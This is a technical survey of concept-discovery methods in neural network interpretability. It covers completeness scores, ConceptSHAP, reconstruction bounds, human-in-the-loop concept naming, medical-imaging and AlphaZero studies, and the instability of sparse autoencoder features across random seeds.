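ConceptSHAP is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the completeness of the whole set.
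- Symmetry: two concepts that always add the same amount get the same share.
- Dummy: a concept that never adds anything gets zero.
- Additivity: if one combines two completeness scores in a weighted sum, the shares combine in the same way.

Even with these axioms, a low share can mean either that a concept matters little or that the list contains others much like it. If A and B are copies of each other and either one alone has a completeness of 0.9, each gets a share of 0.45. If a concept were split into three near-copies, each would get about a third of the original concept's share.

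The calculation also grows quickly with the number of concepts, because each subset of concepts has its own completeness. Four concepts have 16 subsets, while 53 have about nine quadrillion. Yeh and colleagues therefore estimated the shares with kernelSHAP, a regression-based method.

### Tests on shapes and film reviews

Yeh and colleagues tested the search against a known answer by making pictures containing up to 15 kinds of shape in random colours and positions. Each picture had 15 yes/no labels, which depended on only five of the shapes. Some labels depended on combinations, such as whether exactly one of two shapes was present.

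Each method had to return five concepts. Twenty graduate students looked at the ten patches closest to each concept and chose the shape the patches had in common. Each student saw the results of two methods, so eight students judged each method. The researchers counted how many of the five relevant shapes the students found, and how often the students agreed with the most common answer. An automatic score, with a maximum of 1, measured how well the concepts detected the relevant shapes.

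| Method | Relevant shapes found, of 5 | Answers matching the majority, of 5 | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| PCA | 3.875 | 4.375 | 0.876 |
| K-means | 3.75 | 4.75 | 0.864 |
| ACE, with patches in place of segments | 3.0 | 4.625 | 0.741 |

ACE's result shows why coherence is not enough. The students mostly agreed on what its concepts were, but some were repeats and others were shapes with no effect on the labels. The comparison is good evidence that using the model's predictions can help a search find relevant concepts. However, the test made a clean result easier to get, because the relevant shapes were independent of each other and each method returned exactly as many concepts as there were relevant shapes. In photographs, concepts overlap and nobody knows how many there are. One NeurIPS reviewer wanted a similar study on real pictures, and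 another asked how much the results depend on the layer, the number of concepts and the design of the recovery function. Both later said that Yeh and colleagues' reply had answered these points.

For text, Yeh and colleagues used a classifier that was 90% accurate on film reviews. Four concepts had a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 88.8% if guessing gives 50%. As a further check, they added five excerpts close to a concept to the end of every test review and recorded the average prediction, which was 0.516 beforehand (higher is more positive):

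| Frequent words near the concept | Share of completeness | Average prediction with excerpts added |
|---|---|---|
| "worst", "awful", "waste" | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| "not", "too", "even" | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| "like", "see", "love" | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| "excellent", "perfectly", "wonderful" | 0.141 | 0.678 |

The excerpts moved the predictions in the expected directions, which is evidence about reliance that completeness doesn't provide. But the shares don't match the sizes of these effects. The "not" concept has the largest share, although its excerpts lowered the prediction by 0.152, compared with 0.413 for the "worst" concept. Yeh and colleagues suggest that "not" helps with mildly negative reviews, which "worst" can't identify. This makes sense, since a share measures how much a concept adds to accuracy, not how strongly it moves the prediction.

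The published shares also add up to 0.901, although the efficiency axiom requires 0.97. The appendix gives no reason for the gap and mentions only the kernelSHAP regression. The gap may be an estimation error, but with only 16 subsets it would have been practical to calculate the shares exactly. The missing 0.069 is larger than the difference between the shares of "not" and "worst", so their order is uncertain.

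### High completeness without reliance or meaning

The recovery function can make a concept look useful even if the model doesn't use it. For example, suppose a classifier has activations (m, p) and labels a review positive if m is above zero. Its labels are always correct, and it doesn't use p. If p is the only concept on the list and has the same sign as m in 90% of reviews, a flexible recovery function can learn to copy p into the first position, giving (p, 0). The second stage then uses p in place of m and labels 90% of reviews correctly.

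The completeness of p is therefore (90 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.8, and ConceptSHAP assigns all of it to p, even though changing p in the model would never change a prediction. The dummy axiom doesn't prevent this, because p does add accuracy once the recovery function has moved it.

Yeh and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in their 2022 review, which is that scores along even a random direction help predict the label. With enough random directions, the scores can contain all the information the layer has about the label. For a layer with 512 units, it takes 512 random directions to determine the activations exactly, provided no threshold is applied to the scores. A completeness score therefore means little unless it is reported with the number of concepts and compared with the score for the same number of random directions.

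A short list of concepts can be complete and still uninformative. If the second stage is a weighted sum u·h(x), a single concept vector along u recovers every class score and so has a completeness of 1, but it represents only the model's answer. The four film-review concepts come close to this because they amount to negative or positive wording, either strong or mild. They don't show whether the classifier also learned to treat a particular director's name as a sign of praise.

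A complete set of concepts can still make no sense to people. Yeh and colleagues say the model may then be basing its decisions on something that is hard to explain. Alternatively, the search may have chosen an awkward combination of simpler concepts, since completeness depends on the information the scores contain together and not on how the concepts divide it up.

### What a small reconstruction error guarantees

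A concept autoencoder has its own decoder, so a researcher can test it without training a separate recovery function, and this test is stricter. In the example above, a decoder that multiplies p by its concept vector (0, 1) gives (0, p). The second stage would then make the same prediction for every review, and the test would correctly show that p is useless.

In September 2026, Kůr and colleagues published bounds that connect the accuracy of the rebuilt activations to completeness. They use three errors, each a root-mean-square average over inputs:

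- Reconstruction error: the distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones.
- Fidelity error: the difference between the original outputs and those the second stage computes from the rebuilt activations.
- Completeness error: the difference between the original outputs and the best reconstruction of them that any function of the concept scores could give.

They prove that

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

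The left inequality holds because the decoder followed by the second stage is one of the functions that could recover the outputs, so the best function does at least as well. The right inequality assumes that the second stage is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that moving the activations by a distance d never changes the output by more than L × d. Many common networks satisfy this. For a weighted sum, L is the length of the weight vector.

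The k-means example from the previous section shows how the bounds work. The class weights were (1, −1, 0.5), so L = 1.5, and k-means replaced both B and C with (1, 3, 1):

| Input | Distance between original and rebuilt activations | Original class score | Class score after rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1.41 | −3 | −1.5 |
| C | 1.41 | 0 | −1.5 |

The reconstruction error is 1.15, so the fidelity error can be at most 1.5 × 1.15 = 1.73, and here it is 1.22. The completeness error is also 1.22, because someone who knows only that an input is in the cluster of B and C can do no better than predict their average, −1.5.

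A small reconstruction error guarantees that the concepts are nearly complete, but a large one doesn't show that they are incomplete, since the lost activations may not affect the output. The guarantee applies to the sizes of the outputs, not to accuracy, because even a tiny error can change the predicted class when two classes have almost the same score.

Kůr and colleagues also bound how far the concepts' contributions can be from adding up to the prediction. They call this difference the attribution error:

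attribution error ≤ fidelity error + additivity error

The additivity error is the part of the error that remains even if one tries to explain only the output for the rebuilt activations. It is zero if the decoder and the second stage together compute a weighted sum of the concept scores plus a constant, as in ICE. Converting class scores into probabilities breaks this condition.

Additivity also fails when the output is the larger of two scores. In the earlier example, insertion's contributions add up to 2 and occlusion's to 0, while the output is 1. For smoother functions, Kůr and colleagues bound the additivity error by M√(average of ‖s‖⁴), where s contains the concept scores and M limits how fast the slope of the output can change.

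In tests on the last layers of ResNet-50, the fidelity error was about a quarter of its bound just before the class scores and about a tenth one stage earlier. For an autoencoder with a nonlinear decoder, the bound on the attribution error was correct but far too loose to be useful. It was between roughly 1,700 and 2,700, while the additivity error never exceeded 4.5.

The flexibility of the recovery function made little difference in tests by Kůr and colleagues. When they trained new functions to recover the outputs from the concept scores, the error was at most about 9% lower than with the original decoder and second stage. However, the concepts came from methods that rebuild activations, and both layers were close to the output. A search that rewards predicting the label, like the one by Yeh and colleagues, is more likely to produce a recovery function that uses information the model ignores.

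### Examining what the known concepts leave out

A low completeness score tells a researcher that something is missing but not what it is. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ELUDE*, try to find out by explaining as much as possible with labelled concepts and then examining the rest:

1. Collect pictures with yes/no labels for known concepts, and record the class that the model predicts for each picture.
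2. Fit a weighted sum of the labels to those predictions, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.
3. Keep these weights fixed and add a weighted sum of a few directions in the activations, chosen to predict the remaining cases as well as possible.
4. Look at the pictures with the highest and lowest values along each direction.

The order of fitting matters. Fitting both parts together could let the activations alone account for the model's predictions, because the model's last layer already computes its predictions from them.

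They applied this to a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, that recognises scenes. The labels covered 112 objects and parts in ADE20K. They also studied a standard network and a concept bottleneck model that each classify 200 kinds of bird. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of labelled concepts and then computes its output from them.

| Model | Predictions matched by labels alone | After adding directions |
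|---|---|---|
| Scenes, indoor or outdoor | 95.7% | Not needed |
| Scenes, 16 categories | 46.2% | Over 75% with 8 directions |
| Birds, concept bottleneck model | 29.4% | Over 80% with 8 directions |
| Birds, standard network | 26.6% | Close to the maximum only with 32 directions |

For scenes, a weighted sum of all the model's activations, fitted to the same pictures, matched 97.7% of its predictions with two categories and 78.0% with 16. These figures are fairer ceilings than 100% for judging a list of concepts. Six labels from a list of 112 (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) nearly reached the ceiling for indoor and outdoor scenes, but the same list fell far short of the ceiling for 16 categories. How much a list of concepts explains can therefore depend on which categories the model is choosing between.

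The 46.2% probably overstates how good the labels are. The labels matched 99% of the model's "home or hotel" predictions but none of its predictions for seven other categories. Homes and hotels were common in the pictures, so always choosing that category would also have matched a good share of the model's predictions. Unlike the completeness score, this percentage does not subtract what guessing would get.

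The added directions gave some hints about which concepts the labels lacked. With four directions for the 16 scene categories, images at one end of one direction showed castle-like buildings, and images at one end of another showed people eating. Heatmaps of the remainder often highlighted the edges of pictures rather than the main objects, which suggests that the model also uses the surroundings. Ramaswamy and colleagues propose naming such concepts and adding them to the labels, which should leave a smaller remainder.

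For the concept bottleneck model, some of the directions matched single species, such as the roadrunner and the rock wren, which the labels had failed to predict at all. These directions are less helpful, because "roadrunner" is one of the model's answers and a direction for it does not explain how the model recognises the bird.

Missing concepts are only one reason that part of the model's behaviour remains unexplained. The weighted sum uses only whether a concept is present, while the bottleneck model uses how strongly it predicts each concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues think this difference accounts for much of the gap, so the 29.4% doesn't mean that 70% of the model's predictions depend on concepts without labels. A weighted sum also can't express a combination such as "exactly one of these two", even if both concepts have labels.

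A good match also doesn't show that the model relies on the labels. Outdoor pictures usually contain sky, so "sky" would predict the model's answers even if the model used the brightness of the light. Because the method uses the labels first, it attributes to them everything they share with brightness, and the remainder might contain little sign of brightness.

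## What do people contribute to finding and naming concepts?

Ramaswamy and colleagues' method could find directions that the labels had missed, but someone still had to look at the pictures and see that they showed castles or people eating. People can enter the search for concepts at several points:

- Picking examples: someone marks pictures or words that share a property.
- Merging or splitting groups: someone decides that wavy, calm and shiny water are one concept, or that "person" and "face" are two.
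- Naming: someone describes what the members of a group have in common.
- Judging relevance: someone decides whether a basketball classifier should be using jerseys.
- Proposing tests: someone suggests a change to the inputs or the training data that would show whether the concept matters.

### Picking examples with ConceptExtract

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models*, object that pieces of pictures with similar activations may not share anything a person would recognise. Their tool, ConceptExtract, lets a person choose the examples:

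1. Cut the pictures into pieces and record the model's activations for each piece.
2. Arrange the pieces on a screen so that similar activations are close together, and mark the pieces where the model makes errors.
3. Ask the user to pick a few pieces that have some property and a few that don't.
4. Train a small network on the activations of these pieces to give every other piece a score from 0 to 1 for the property.
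5. Let the user correct the network's mistakes, especially the confident ones, and train it again.

The small network is a probe. Unlike in ordinary probing, the user thinks of the concept while looking at the model's errors.

In one case study, the model had to find lost cargo on roads by labelling every pixel as cargo, road or background. A user noticed that it sometimes missed cargo in the shadow of a tree and trained a "shadow" probe. The model turned out to perform worse on pictures with shadows. Zhao and colleagues then added artificial shadows to the cargo in the training pictures and measured how well the predicted regions overlapped with the true ones, in percent:

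| Model | Cargo, before | Cargo, after | Road, before | Road, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-FCN | 50.6 | 53.1 | 75.8 | 83.6 |
| DeepLabV3+ | 57.4 | 58.6 | 82.8 | 82.8 |

Both models got slightly better at finding cargo, as the user's hypothesis predicts. But the largest gain was for the road in the first model, even though the shadows were on the cargo, so some of the improvement may have come from something else, such as the extra training.

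Zhao and colleagues also compared the user's choices with a standard procedure in which a person labels the pieces for which the probe's predictions are least certain. The user's choices gave better probes for both concepts tested. For one of them, labelling about 3% of the data was enough for 80% of the 100 highest-scoring pieces to be correct. But the user also cropped the examples to show only the concept, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from choosing them.

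A concept that is obvious to the user may still be poorly encoded in the model. Only about half of the 50 highest-scoring pieces for "dog" showed dogs when using activations from the road model, compared with about 90% when using activations from VGG-16, a general image classifier. This makes sense because the road model has to recognise cargo, but not what kind it is.

The paper has no user study. One industry expert gave favourable feedback after watching a demonstration on a video call.

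### Exploring concepts with ConceptExplainer

*ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for people who aren't machine-learning experts. The tool runs ACE on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and shows the concepts it finds with their TCAV scores. For 143 ImageNet classes, this produced 1,211 concepts, too many to keep in mind, so the tool groups similar concepts from different classes, such as the snow behind huskies and the snow behind wolves. Users can change the number of groups, label them, and look up which concepts affect a class or a single picture.

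Ten people tried the tool, nine of them computer science graduate students and one a data analyst. None had heard of concept-based explanations. They judged which of a class's concepts made sense, compared two classes that the network often confused, and worked out what the network had learned about seven kinds of vehicle. They then explored freely and rated the tool on seven-point scales. Sessions lasted 86 minutes on average.

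The ratings were mostly positive, and a couple of participants noticed without being asked that some pictures labelled "tiger cat" showed tigers. But participants sometimes got stuck on concepts whose pieces had nothing visible in common, and four had trouble matching a concept to its place in a picture. One wanted to know why the word "police" counted against "police van", which the tool could not explain.

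The study shows that people could use the tool, but it does not show that the tool helped them understand the network better. Huang and colleagues did not compare the tool with another one or check the participants' conclusions with new tests. A participant who wrongly concluded that the network recognises cars by their windows could have given the tool the same high rating as one who was right.

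### Asking specialists about visible changes

StylEx, a method that Google researchers published in 2021, shows people a concept by changing it in a picture. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, applied it to eight classification tasks with chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and photographs of the outside of the eye. They proceeded as follows:

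1. Train a classifier for the task.
2. Train an image generator to reproduce the pictures realistically. The reproductions must also get the same output from the classifier, which encourages the generator to preserve details that the classifier uses.
3. Turn each of the generator's internal settings up and down in 1,000 pictures, and count how often the classifier's probability changes by more than 0.15. The generator had 5,952 settings, but they skipped the first 2,048, which tended to produce unrealistic pictures.
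4. Keep the settings that often change the output and do so in a consistent direction, usually about ten per classifier.
5. Show a panel of specialists how five pictures change with each setting, and ask what is changing and why it might affect the classifier.

Because the third step changes the input and measures the output, it gives direct evidence that the classifier responds to something in the change. The panel, which included clinicians, machine-learning engineers and social scientists, had to work out what that was. These are some of its interpretations:

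| Condition to predict | Change that raises the prediction | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes reaching from the edge of the lens towards its centre | A known sign of cataract |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker, denser eyeliner | Women wear eyeliner more often and have lower haemoglobin |
| High blood sugar | Paler eyelid margins | Possibly a gland disease associated with diabetes |
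| High blood sugar | A thinner ring around the cornea | The sickest older patients had left the screening programme that supplied the pictures |

The eyeliner interpretation has some further support. Lang and colleagues had trained the same network to predict sex, and adding eyeliner also raised its prediction of "female". Eyeliner is a spurious feature that a doctor might not have thought to list as a concept.

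The interpretation of the corneal ring is less secure. The medical experts first expected a thicker ring to raise the prediction, because both the ring and blood sugar tend to increase with age. They came up with the explanation about the screening programme only after learning that a thicker ring lowered the prediction. Plots of the data supported this explanation, but the example shows that experts can find a plausible story for either direction. Asking them to predict the direction before they see it would be an easy check on every interpretation.

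The paper's chest X-ray example is a similar warning. The abstract links underexposed X-rays to a prediction of "abnormal", but the results section links overexposed ones to that prediction. The panel's explanation was that sicker patients more often have X-rays taken with portable machines, whose exposure varies more, and this would fit either finding.

The panel also discussed only the changes that one expert in each field had chosen, partly for how clear and physiologically plausible they looked. This saves time but can exclude the strangest features that a classifier uses. Most panel members co-wrote the paper. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that experts could not make sense of some changes. The panel's successes therefore don't show how much of the classifiers' behaviour people can interpret.

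### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used a harder test of whether people can understand a concept. They extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and checked whether grandmasters could use them.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, Schut and colleagues took the continuation that it preferred and several worse ones. They then looked for a concept vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

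v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations after the same number of moves in the preferred continuation and in a worse one. A vector of zeros satisfies this formula too, so the actual computation presumably requires v·z⁺ to be larger by some margin.

Most of the resulting vectors were not worth showing to anyone, so they filtered them:

- Difficulty: they only used positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength preferred different moves.
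- Teachability: they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, and checked how often it then chose the same move as the final version in new positions. Filtering at this stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
- Novelty: they removed a concept unless its vector was easier to rebuild from the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games. This removed another 27.1% of the remainder.

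Fewer than 2% of the concepts were left. Four grandmasters took part in the study, three rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each phase | Correct before | Correct after |
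|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

The grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one of its puzzles, AlphaZero first moved a bishop to g5 to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's position, then retreated to e3. One grandmaster moved the bishop straight to e3. That player solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it.

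This is encouraging, but the study had no control group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned AlphaZero's general style, such as giving up material for space, rather than the specific concepts. Schut and colleagues controlled for this when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped less than training it on a concept's positions. The same comparison with grandmasters would have made the study much more convincing.

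The grandmasters learned from examples without being given a name for any concept. A probe also learns from examples, so a researcher who can't describe a concept in words may still be able to collect enough examples to probe for it.

### Naming units from a fixed list

People can't inspect every unit of a sparse autoencoder that has thousands, so a common shortcut is to match each unit to a word from a list. Haque, Sultan and colleagues (2026) do this in *MEDCONCEPT* for Merlin, a model that represents abdominal CT scans and text in the same space. They train a sparse autoencoder on Merlin's activations for the scans, then name each unit after the medical term whose text representation is closest in direction to the unit's concept vector. The terms come from a public collection of medical vocabularies, and ChatGPT added synonyms.

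This raises the same problem that Räz sees in network dissection, because some term is always the closest, even if nothing on the list fits. Suppose that a unit responds to a noise pattern from one hospital's scanner, and that its cosine similarity to "ascites" (fluid in the abdomen) is 0.09, higher than to any other term. The method would call it "ascites". Setting a minimum similarity would prevent this error but leave the unit unnamed. A dictionary of diseases and body parts is especially likely to leave out spurious features like the eyeliner and X-ray exposure that Lang and colleagues found.

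Haque and colleagues tested the names by using MedGemma, a medical language model, to check whether each scan's radiology report supported the names of the most active units. With the top 25 units, the median share of supported names was about 30% to 35% on one dataset and below 10% on the other, where the report either contradicted or did not support more than 80% of the names.

Haque and colleagues point out that radiologists often leave out normal or minor findings, so a name can be correct even if the report doesn't support it. A report can also support a name that doesn't describe what the unit responds to. For example, "liver" fits almost every abdominal scan. Haque and colleagues don't say how often reports would support terms picked at random from the dictionary, so even the 30% to 35% is hard to interpret. They do acknowledge that the dictionary can't cover every finding.

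### Describing units with a multimodal model

Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, avoid the list by asking a model that accepts both pictures and text to write the description. They used GPT-4V, which OpenAI released in 2023:

1. Find the pictures that activate a unit most.
2. Keep a subset of pictures that are similar to each other.
3. Put them in a grid and ask GPT-4V what they have in common.
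4. Ask a language model for closely related concepts. If the description is "golden retriever", these would be other breeds of dog.
5. Generate new pictures of the described concept and of the related ones.
6. Compare every picture of the concept with every picture of a related one, and compute the share of pairs in which the first activates the unit more.

Suppose three new pictures of golden retrievers give activations of 5, 4 and 3, and two of corgis give 3.5 and 1. The retriever has the higher activation in five of the six retriever-corgi pairs, so the score is 5/6 = 0.83. If the comparison pictures showed cars, with activations near zero, the score would be 1. But a unit that responds equally to all dogs would also score 1 against cars, so comparing similar concepts is a better test of the description.

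Hoang and colleagues report that their descriptions match the units' behaviour better than names from a fixed set. But the procedure can miss a unit's second meaning. If a unit responds to both golden retrievers and school buses, the second step may keep only the retrievers. The test then compares retrievers with other dogs and gives a high score without showing the unit a bus. Newer models may write better descriptions than GPT-4V, but they would have the same problem if they were given only the retrievers. Checking the description against a random sample of the unit's other strong activations would be a simple way to find the buses.

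### Do people see meanings that aren't there?

People are good at finding patterns, so they may see a familiar meaning in an ambiguous group, as in Räz's example of the aeroplane and the shiny tube. Language models that learned from people's descriptions may do the same. Several tests can check for this, but they measure different things.

Odd-one-out tasks, like the one Ghorbani and colleagues used for ACE, test whether people see a group as coherent without requiring them to name it. But a group can look coherent to people for a reason unrelated to why the network groups its members together.

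In blind naming, people describe a group without knowing which class it comes from or what others have called it. If their names differ, at least some must be wrong or incomplete, but people who agree may share the same mistake. A stronger version gives the name to someone who has never seen the group, asks them to find new examples, and checks whether those activate the unit. Hoang and colleagues' test is similar, because their image generator receives captions based on the description and not the original pictures.

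Predicting the model's output is the most demanding test, because a plausible name for a concept is not enough to pass it. In the CRAFT experiments, for example, people could often pick the odd one out, but the concepts didn't help them predict how a classifier would label foxes. The grandmasters had to predict AlphaZero's moves in new positions, so their improvement is better evidence of understanding than favourable ratings of a tool.

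The tool that produces an explanation can also mislead people about the classifier. Schneider and Vlachos (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, train a decoder to rebuild pictures from a classifier's activations. If a colour or shape is missing from the rebuilt picture, the classifier may have discarded it, or the decoder may have failed to reproduce it. They therefore show people a third picture, from an autoencoder of the same design trained only to reproduce pictures. If a detail is missing from both rebuilt pictures, its absence is not evidence about the classifier. They report that even non-experts could use these comparisons to identify concepts that the classifier had kept or discarded.

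Expert panels could use a similar control. Lang and colleagues could have mixed in visible changes that had no effect on the classifier, without telling the panel which ones they were, and measured how often the specialists found a convincing medical explanation for those changes.

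## Do discovered concepts belong to the model or to the method?

People can only name and judge the concepts that a search returns, and the search has its own settings, including a constraint on the scores, the number of units, and the random starting weights. If different settings would have produced different concepts, a convincing name isn't evidence that the model represents the thing named.

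### Why the activations cannot choose the concepts

We can rewrite any decomposition Z = HU as (HR)(R⁻¹U), where R is an invertible matrix. In the earlier example, we can call u₁ = (1, 0, 1) "stripes" and u₂ = (0, 1, 0) "grass". If we replace u₁ with u₁ + u₂ = (1, 1, 1) and keep u₂, the explanation uses the concepts "stripes on grass" and "grass" instead.

| Input | Activations | Scores for stripes and grass | Scores for stripes on grass and grass |
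|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0, 2) | 2 and 0 | 2 and −2 |
| B | (0, 3, 0) | 0 and 3 | 0 and 3 |
| C | (2, 3, 2) | 2 and 3 | 2 and 1 |

Both descriptions rebuild every activation exactly, so they give the same class scores, and completeness can't distinguish between them either. But they explain the scores differently. With the class weights (1, −1, 0.5), the first concept has a weight of 1.5 in the original description and 0.5 in the new one. The concepts contribute 3 and −3 to C's score in the original description, and 1 and −1 in the new one.

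NMF would reject the new description because of input A's score of −2.

Changing the picture is more informative than removing a concept from the activations. Setting the first score to zero in C lowers the class score by 3 in one description and by 1 in the other, and both results are true of the model, so removal doesn't settle the matter. Now suppose that erasing the stripes from picture C produces B's activations, with a class score of −3. Both descriptions fit the existing data equally well, but only the original predicts this result. The new one predicts (0, 1, 0) and a class score of −1.

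### Assumptions that make the answer unique

In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) ask when a method is guaranteed to find the right concepts. They cite Locatello and colleagues (2019), who showed that, without further assumptions, unlabelled data cannot determine a representation that separates the factors behind the data.

In their setting, K factors with scores z produce a picture, and the layer's activations are Dz for some invertible K × K matrix D. A method identifies the factors if it recovers each score separately, up to its order and scale. The guarantee depends on the following conditions:

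| Method | Condition on the scores | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Uncorrelated, with different variances | The concept vectors are at right angles |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Independent, and at most one has a normal distribution | None |
| Disjoint mechanisms | None | Small changes in different factors affect separate pixels |
| Independent mechanisms | None | Small changes in different factors alter the picture in directions at right angles |

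ICA looks for directions along which the scores are independent. It needs non-normal scores because two independent normal scores with equal variance form a round cloud of points that looks the same after any rotation, so the original directions can't be recovered from it. The last two methods, which Leemann and colleagues propose, also require the network to be unaffected by changes in the picture that come from none of the factors.

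These conditions are strict. In one of the paper's examples, an image classifier mistakes a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern, because most pictures of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds. This correlation means that the guarantees for PCA and ICA don't apply. Darkness also changes nearly every pixel, including the lantern's, so the condition about separate pixels fails too.

The theorems also assume as many factors as dimensions, whereas SAEs are usually used to find many more concepts than the layer has units. SAEs rely instead on the assumption that each input contains only a few concepts. Researchers can test how far this assumption narrows the choice of concepts in practice by comparing repeated runs.

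### Different seeds, different features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 units each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both were trained on the same eight billion word pieces in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

The same feature can have a different position in each SAE, so Paulo and Belrose paired the units one to one to maximise their average cosine similarity (1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles). They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they matched units by encoder or decoder vectors, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of the features were shared, and the figure was 30% for SAEs with 131,000 units on Llama 3 8B.

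Adding more runs helped slowly, and with nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight SAEs. Features without a close match tended to have poorer automatic descriptions, but some had good ones. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the feature was active. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher who used the first SAE to choose concepts for probing might include legal citations, while one who used the second might not.

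Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 units each on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a decoder vector with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs.

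That is a more favourable result than Paulo and Belrose's, although the models and sizes differ. The kind of SAE also matters. The table includes JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each unit:

| SAE | Average active units | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
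| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The model is the same in every row, so the differences in stability come from the method. The ReLU version is more stable but has poorer reconstruction. JumpReLU, however, matches the second TopK version's reconstruction with a third as many unstable features. Longer training doesn't remove the instability, since the unstable share in the main TopK setting levelled off at about 8% after ten billion word pieces.

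Restricting the concept vectors of SAEs can also make them more stable. The archetypal SAE (Fel and colleagues, 2025) requires each concept vector to be a weighted average of real activations, as Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) explain in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*. This excludes directions far from anything the model computes, but it doesn't determine a unique set of concept vectors. In the example above, half of A, a quarter of B and a quarter of C give (1.5, 1.5, 1.5), so the constraint would allow "stripes on grass".

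Stability also doesn't guarantee correctness. PCA returns the same directions on every run, but in the earlier example its directions mixed the two concepts. Comparing repeated runs can reveal features that depend on the seed, but not mistakes the method makes every time.

### What the unstable features are like

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features tend to be rare and superficial. They were active on 0.18% of word pieces on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and in 11.3% of those of stable features.

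Unstable features also had less effect on the model. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of stable features and sets of unstable features four times as large, since unstable features are active less often. Switching off the stable ones still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's prediction of the next word. This is good evidence about average behaviour, but it is less reassuring for someone looking for a rare shortcut. A feature that is active on one word piece in 500 barely changes an average, even if it determines the prediction whenever it is active.

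The features may be unstable because an SAE can divide up the same region of activation space in several equally good ways. Gerasimov and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial activations made from 100 known concepts in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time. They also recovered the plane, but features for the 20 concepts in it reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. Any two different directions in a plane are enough to describe every point in it, so different runs can learn different ones.

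In GPT-2, the main directions among one run's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. However, the unstable features occupy a large region, about 59% to 65% of the layer's dimensions (compared with about 80% for the stable ones) by a measure called effective rank. Two random regions of that size would also overlap a good deal. More convincing evidence comes from a classifier trained to recognise one run's unstable vectors, which worked about equally well on another's. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises in this way.

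### Features from networks that have learned nothing

A discovered concept can also come from the data. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues (2025), who trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and still got plausible automatic descriptions. A random network still computes different activations for different words, so an SAE can find a unit for a word or a group of similar spellings. The description may be accurate, but it describes a pattern that was already in the text.

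Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test with an untrained copy of GPT-2. The descriptions could again score highly, but the share of features that stayed stable across seeds fell sharply, and most features were unstable over a wide range of similarity thresholds. Testing stability can therefore reveal a failure that description scores don't show, at least for this model and this kind of SAE.

### Splitting, absorption and the search for atoms

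The size of the SAE also affects which concepts it finds. A general feature in a small SAE can *split* into several narrower ones in a larger SAE. In *absorption*, a general feature remains but fails to activate on some examples that fit it. Paulo and Belrose describe a feature for words that start with L, which may not activate on "lion" because another unit does. The sparsity constraint encourages this because one active unit, whose vector combines "starts with L" and "lion", can replace two. A researcher who looked only at the general unit might conclude that the model treats "lion" as an exception.

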